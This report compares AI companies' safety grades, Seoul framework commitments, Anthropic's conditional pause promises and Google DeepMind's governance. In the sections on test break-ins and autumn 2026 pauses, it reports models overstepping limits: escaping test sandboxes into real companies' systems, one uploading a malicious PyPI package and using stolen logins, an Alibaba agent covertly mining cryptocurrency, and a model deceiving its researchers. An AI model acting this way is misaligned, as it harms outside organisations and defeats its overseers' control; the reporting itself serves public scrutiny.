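The three leading labs take the first three places in the best-known ranking of AI companies' safety practices. Further down, rank matches competitive standing less closely. The ranking rewards disclosure as well as care, and a good grade does not mean that a company's models are harmless. In 2026, models from each of the four companies with the best grades broke into real organisations' computers during tests.

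### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Existential safety means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

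The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The table sets these scores beside each company's standing on the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, from October and November 2026.

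| Company | Safety score, Dec 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey | Capability score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | First |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Yes | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | Yes | 60 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | 50 at most |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | Yes | 32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | No | Unknown |
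| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | No | Outside the first six |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | No | 32 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No | 25 |

The widest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta, so the leading labs do form a separate group. Mistral has the lowest safety score and the lowest known capability score. But Z.ai and DeepSeek tie on capability, and Z.ai's safety score is nearly twice DeepSeek's. The Index leaves out Moonshot and Amazon.

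No company in the ranking scored above a C+. None of the three leading labs got more than a D+ for existential safety, and reviewers found that even these labs had "no explicit safety strategy". The reviewers also criticised all three, along with Meta, for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

### xAI's fall and Meta's rise

Companies differ in too many ways for a single ranking to show how competitive position affects them. Following one company as its position changes is more useful, and xAI and Meta both moved between the last two editions.

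xAI briefly led the field with Grok 4. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave xAI 1.17, less than half of Anthropic's 2.67. The institute advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. Having the top model had evidently not made xAI careful. Its score then fell to 0.65 and it dropped from fourth place to seventh, while its models were also losing ground.

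Meta went from sixth place to fourth and was the only company whose score rose. Its models were also catching up, at least in coding. Both companies' grades therefore moved in the direction the simple theory predicts, falling for the company that fell behind and rising for the one that was catching up.

Changes in disclosure could explain much of this. xAI answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one, while Meta did the reverse. Going by the published letter grades, about three quarters of xAI's fall came from two domains, governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D). Both depend heavily on what a company tells outsiders, and 16 of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies alone. Meta's largest gain was also in information sharing. Reviewers also credited Meta with a fuller safety framework and noticed a change in its attitude towards the risks of advanced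 AI after a leadership reshuffle. The new leadership may have affected Meta's grades more than its competitive position did.

The measure also changed. The panel lost two members and gained one, and the institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. These changes make small score differences meaningless, such as the 0.03 points that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C, but they are unlikely to explain why xAI lost almost half its score.

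### Who kept the Seoul promise?

A set of promises companies made in May 2024 provides a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's grades. The British and South Korean governments announced that month that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to set out which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

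Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to the evaluation group METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 12 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

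All three leading labs kept the promise to publish a safety framework, compared with 9 of the other 17 signatories. This is fairly weak evidence that safety records match competitive standing, because if 12 of the 20 companies had published for reasons unrelated to their position, all three leading labs would still be among them 19% of the time. Several companies far behind the leaders, such as Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea, also published frameworks, while Mistral did not.

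Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) checks the 12 documents for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development. The three leading labs' frameworks had all nine, but so did those of Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Amazon's had eight, xAI's six and Cohere's four. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes. G42's example suggests that a company does not need a frontier model to write a thorough policy, though METR's count doesn't measure whether companies follow their policies.

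Nationality and rank predict about equally well which signatories published. Counting Google as American, 9 of the 11 American signatories had published by December 2025, but none of the 3 Chinese signatories had.

### What else could explain the grades

Disclosure is the most obvious alternative explanation. The five companies that answered the 2026 survey hold the top five places in the Index, and the four that did not answer hold the bottom four. Only one of the 126 ways to choose five companies from nine produces that split. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, but it probably raises scores more by giving reviewers evidence of practices that they would otherwise have to mark as absent. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

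The results by domain are similar. The leading labs' advantage over Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is much smaller in current harms, where the Index comes closest to measuring outcomes because it covers test results and real incidents rather than written policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C in that domain, one step above the two Chinese companies' C-. In information sharing, the two labs got a B-, five steps above the Chinese companies' D. Meta got a D- in current harms, despite its stronger models. The current harms domain also has weaknesses, since a company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits than one with few.

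Money and staff also help a company score well. Outside testing, safety research and rewards for people who report flaws require both, and Anthropic can afford more of them than Mistral can. But xAI, Meta and Alibaba have plenty of money and still scored badly. Other indicators, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, cost almost nothing, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. Because any company could do so, a missing policy is better evidence of a company's priorities than a missing research programme.

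The law also affects what companies publish. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the institute observes that five companies produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese law requires security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, but no binding national rule addresses the severe risks that these frameworks cover. A Chinese company can therefore comply with Chinese law and still score poorly on the Index. The lack of such a rule cannot explain Mistral's low score, because Mistral is subject to European law. Mistral also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign, yet Meta's safety score is four times as high.

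The graders are not neutral about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel might favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe and mark down Mistral, whose leaders often dismiss the subject. These views should matter most in the existential safety domain. Leaving that domain out and averaging the published letter grades for the other five keeps the first four and the last three companies in the same order. The panel's views may have lowered every company's grades, but they probably did not create the ranking.

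Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose business users can add the safety controls their work requires. The complaint has some basis, since one indicator measures whether a developer stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But that is one of 37 indicators, and Mistral got an F in five of the six domains. Open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey, and Z.ai, which also publishes its weights, scored more than twice as high.

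Nine companies, only three of them leading labs, are too few to separate these explanations. But xAI had a lead and still scored a D, which suggests that a lead is not enough to make a company careful. Disclosure, law and the people in charge each explain some cases that competitive position does not.

### The best-graded companies had the break-ins

The grades do not account for a series of incidents that became public from late July 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. Developers often test a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In several of these tests, models got into real organisations' computers.

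OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, on July 21. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three organisations and urged other labs to do similar reviews. Anthropic later found a fourth.

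Meta followed in early August, saying that a model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular, the testing firm that ran the exercise, said it had notified the labs concerned in late July. Google was the last to disclose, confirming the incidents only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

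The most serious of Anthropic's four cases involved Claude Mythos 5. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. It registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

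Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

These incidents are poor evidence that the four companies are less careful than the rest. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues of its own had led to the Gemini incident and to similar ones at other labs. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, which is standard in tests meant to show what a model can do without them. A developer that never runs these tests cannot have this kind of accident, but it may not learn what its model can do until after customers or criminals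 find out.

Companies also find more incidents when they look harder. After the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Mistral has made a comparable search, so the absence of reports from them is not reassuring. In one mid-tier case that did come to light, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during routine training and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity before its researchers did, and the company described the episode in a research paper. The model had 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

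### A careful developer can have a more dangerous model

The break-ins show why a developer's care has to be judged separately from what its models could do if that care failed. Mythos 5, which came from the company with the best safety grade, worked through a long chain of steps that a weaker model would probably not have finished. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for them, some for less than $50 a run. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after its public release. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the scores as certifying how safely individual models perform.

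Careless developers can do serious harm without a frontier model. Researchers found that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. Other companies' image generators could have made such images if their developers had allowed it. The harm came from weak safeguards on a product with a very large audience, and xAI's F for current harms reflects this kind of failure.

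Models can become more capable without becoming more dangerous. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic believes changes in training explain the improvement, though it could not identify a single cause. It also cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

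Mid-tier developers are reaching the same abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot is not among the nine companies in the Index or the 20 Seoul signatories, so neither measure shows how carefully it handles a model with these abilities.

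## How do the leading labs tie their safety promises to their rivals?

All three leading labs have published safety frameworks and left themselves some room to do less if other developers do less. Anthropic has explained how in the most detail. Its policy contains conditional commitments, which are safety promises that apply only if rivals' behavior or position in the race meets stated conditions. These would require Anthropic to delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead or if its closest rivals were also careful, but not if a careless rival were close behind.

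### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had published this kind of framework before, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If those safeguards weren't ready, it promised not to train or release the model. These rules depended on what Anthropic's own models could do, regardless of what OpenAI or Google did.

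Anthropic loosened some details well before it gave up the main promise. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. When Claude Opus 4 came out two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

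The main promise lasted until February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The policy now has two lists of precautions: those Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. For a model that could help someone with a science degree build a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet both lists. The lists differ much more for AI that can take over AI research. Under the industry list, developers should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, central records of its AI development and regular tests of how its models behave.

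Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. Its Appendix A contains three promises that depend on competitors.

### The three promises in Appendix A

Two of the promises apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two years normally would. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

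Anthropic may be close to that threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The threshold is stricter because it compares overall progress in capabilities with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November.

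The first promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control. But the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a two-month lead can produce a delay of two months at most. The size of the lead also limits how careful the leader can be in the race model from Armstrong and colleagues.

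The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make its own strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

The third promise covers individual safeguards and applies to any model. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

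### What binds when two labs are nearly level

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and expects OpenAI to finish one six weeks later. Anthropic then cannot claim that no competitor will soon have such a model, so the first promise does not apply. Whether the second promise applies depends on how careful OpenAI is and how much of that care Anthropic can see.

| Nearest rival | Rival's safety | Promise that applies | Must Anthropic delay? |
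|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Any | Clear lead | Yes, until it has a strong argument or loses its lead |
| Six weeks behind | Strong, as is that of every other close rival | Careful competition | Yes, until its protection matches theirs |
| Six weeks behind | Weak or unknown | None | No |
| Six weeks behind | Weak overall, but with one better and affordable safeguard | Single safeguard | No, but it must try to match the safeguard |

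A mid-tier developer can also affect whether Anthropic has to delay. Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", but if three months counts, Moonshot alone would keep Anthropic from having a clear lead. The second promise would then apply only if there were also strong evidence about Moonshot's safety, which is hard to get because the company is missing from both the AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments. Moonshot could therefore release Anthropic from both promises to delay, even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind were very careful.

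This could easily happen. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than a year. If he is right, the first promise would seldom apply for long.

Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because both promises to delay apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. The leading labs make that evidence harder to find by keeping their strongest models private for a time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

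Anthropic has some duties even when no promise to delay applies. It might conclude that the industry is creating a high level of risk but still go ahead, partly because its own model would add little to that risk. It must then explain how its models and precautions compare with competitors', what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument that its model adds little risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report.

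Anthropic may also pause in any other circumstances. Version 3.0 already allowed this, but Anthropic made it explicit in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. The policy now states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where Appendix A doesn't require it. This gives outsiders some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but the company could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

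### How the other companies' clauses differ

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead starts with fixed requirements and lets the company relax them if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. With a careless rival six weeks behind, this last condition sets a minimum standard for OpenAI that Appendix A doesn't set for Anthropic, though that standard may be low if the rival is very careless.

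Google DeepMind's reservation is broader and vaguer than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't set out tests for deciding when other developers' choices would change its own.

Meta's promise to stop developing dangerous models depended on what its rivals' models could already do. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The promise doesn't apply if another company's model already makes the same attack possible. A developer several months behind the frontier would therefore almost never have to stop under this rule, however dangerous its model was. Meta has since published a fuller framework, so the wording may have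 changed.

### Is a conditional promise better than none?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gan's race model supports only part of this argument. In the model, one lab's restraint still lowers the danger, though far less than a common rule would, but the model doesn't include the careless rival that worries Anthropic.

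Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the rewrite. The company had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that they are safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials could help, but stronger models exist by the time they finish. Some precautions are also beyond any one company. RAND, an American research organisation, has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

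The most serious criticism is that Anthropic judges both its own lead and the danger of its models. If it wants to go ahead, it can conclude that a rival is close or that it has the risk under control, and either conclusion ends its duty to delay under the first promise. It also has a lot of money at stake, having raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

The policy has some checks on this. At least 200 employees must see Anthropic's risk reports in full, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outside researchers couldn't assess the danger, at least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the full version and publish an opinion. But that reviewer cannot block a release. The yearly outside audit covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its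 decisions were right.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, responds to the complaint that the company has broken a binding promise. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to think the policy was more binding. This is a fair reading of the old policy, but it also suggests that the public had been relying on a weaker promise than it thought.

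GovAI cautiously sides with Anthropic because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It welcomes the new risk reports, though they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that all three leading labs and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause. But the clauses from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described above date from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so it cannot have prompted them.

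### The race to the top

Anthropic also tries to change how its rivals behave through what it calls the race to the top, in which one company's good safety practice pushes others to match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account is hard to check because Amodei doesn't name any of the companies or practices.

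Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing safety methods works more directly, because rivals can adopt a technique without paying to invent it. The third promise in Appendix A lets rivals influence Anthropic in the same way, by requiring it to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is reasonable.

Amodei writes that the race to the top is more powerful for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. A mid-tier developer could plausibly influence the leading labs by publishing its methods, because a good filter for questions about biological weapons, for example, is useful whoever invented it. Influence through recruitment probably depends more on rank, because a rival will care about losing a candidate only if it wanted to hire that person too.

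Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A leading lab that wants more influence over safety must keep building stronger models, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he does not estimate how Anthropic's influence on safety compares with the acceleration it causes. Doing so would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

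Safety frameworks are the best evidence that practices spread between labs. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, three and eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic may have influenced them, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Some companies have also adopted filters similar to Anthropic's for questions about biological weapons.

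California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape these laws. If so, this may be its most lasting influence, because the laws also apply to companies that don't want to copy Anthropic. Among developers behind the frontier, Cohere and Naver adopted frameworks voluntarily, but Mistral and Z.ai did not.

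### What the labs did alone in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for the other to do the same. They were nearly level at the time, and their best models were tied on Epoch AI's index in October. When labs are this close, Appendix A may require no delay, so they behaved better than a reader of the policy would have expected.

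Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI had paused first. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety bar. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the break-ins that became public in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The teams it reassigned had to meet security criteria before they could return to their usual work. Even so, neither company was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

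In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. The following week it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

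OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, within 50 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model's safety document, is dated November 17. The new model ranked second on the Intelligence Index, so the cancellation did little visible damage to OpenAI's position. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, since businesses would not want to give long tasks to an agent that deceives people and ignores its limits.

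Anthropic's decision in November is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones.

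Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Moonshot was 93 days behind the frontier in early December. If all 42 days of the delay carried over to Anthropic's next release and Moonshot kept up its pace, a 93-day lead would shrink to 51 days. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

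## How much can Google DeepMind decide for itself?

Google DeepMind builds some of the world's most capable models, but it is a unit of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, controls its budget, its chips and the products that use its models. The people who cancelled a model at OpenAI and postponed a training run at Anthropic were running their whole companies, and nobody at Google DeepMind has that authority. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win independent oversight of their work, without lasting success.

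### From London start-up to Google unit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders' conditions included a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google set up the board but never published its membership. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the sale had come with a contract giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. There is no public sign that the contract still has any effect.

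The founders later negotiated for a separate legal structure. One model was the company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. They had little to bargain with, because DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI research group. Hassabis led the combined lab, which gave him more influence over Google's main AI products but also made him responsible for delivering them. The military condition did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

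Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis had already moved away from daily management, so the change may be smaller than the titles suggest. His new post could also give him more say at Alphabet, but the lab no longer has its own chief executive.

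### Who can stop a model?

Google's published rules are clearer about when a model needs approval than about who must approve it. The table shows how Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds.

| Decision | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep developing the model | Google judges that its weights are secure enough | Not named |
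| Use it for high-risk work inside Google | For risks from automated AI research or loss of control, Google accepts the remaining risk | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Release it | Google accepts the remaining risk | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Tell a government about a serious unmitigated danger | None; Google only "aims" to do so | Not named |
| Change the framework | Google reviews the new version | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

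Other Google documents name some of the bodies involved. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the lab's own Launch Review forum approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, can only make recommendations. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety assessments and puts safeguards in place.

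Google DeepMind's staff therefore seem to make the first decision on a release. Google has not said publicly what happens if they refuse and Pichai disagrees. The Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers gave the lab a C overall, found it unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executives. It advised Google to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, also calls the framework's governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their safety advisers, but that power is publicly known.

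The framework gives even less help to someone who wants to stop training. Google must have safeguards against misuse ready before a release, but it can keep developing the model without them as long as it considers the weights secure. Managers can still stop a training run, but the framework would rarely require them to, because Google weakened its earlier promises to pause.

Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The opposite finding could have brought the model under a stricter threshold, for which the framework recommends much stronger protection against theft. Google may well be right, but it would have had to pay for the extra protection.

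### Hassabis's terms for slowing down

Hassabis backed a slowdown twice in 2026, on different terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. The Future of Life Institute groups this with later offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. All of them depend on well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The offers leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. Taken literally, Hassabis's condition would let a single mid-tier developer prevent the pause by refusing to join.

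His second statement came on September 12, hours after Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's plan does not require China to join from the start, and it limits any slowdown to American companies' lead over Chinese ones. Hassabis therefore supported a milder measure than a pause, with an easier condition to meet. He made no promise on Google's behalf, and he had stopped running the lab five weeks earlier.

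Google's releases did not visibly slow down. In July the company was already carrying out what it called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" (9to5Google, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4*, 2026). Pichai said the August reshuffle would accelerate work on AGI (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). On October 28, 46 days after Hassabis's post, Kavukcuoglu announced Google's strongest model so far (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google had released Gemini 4 Argon to the public 15 days earlier.

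These releases are weak evidence that Google ignored Hassabis, because it had probably trained most of both models before September. Google also took some care with Argon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google first gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and voluntarily offered the US government early access. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the second half of 2026, and Google has not announced a similar pause. Its next large training run will be a better test of whether it heeds Hassabis.

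Google's record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state laws on frontier AI. That July it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, while warning that European rules could slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute advised Google to align its policy positions with its leaders' safety statements. Google lobbies for the whole company, so the gap between its positions and Hassabis's statements may reflect his limited influence outside the lab rather than insincerity.

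### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has made several promises about outside testing, and in 2025 British politicians accused it of breaking one. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Google DeepMind and other leading companies agreed to collaborate with governments on safety evaluations, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In Seoul six months later, Google also promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models.

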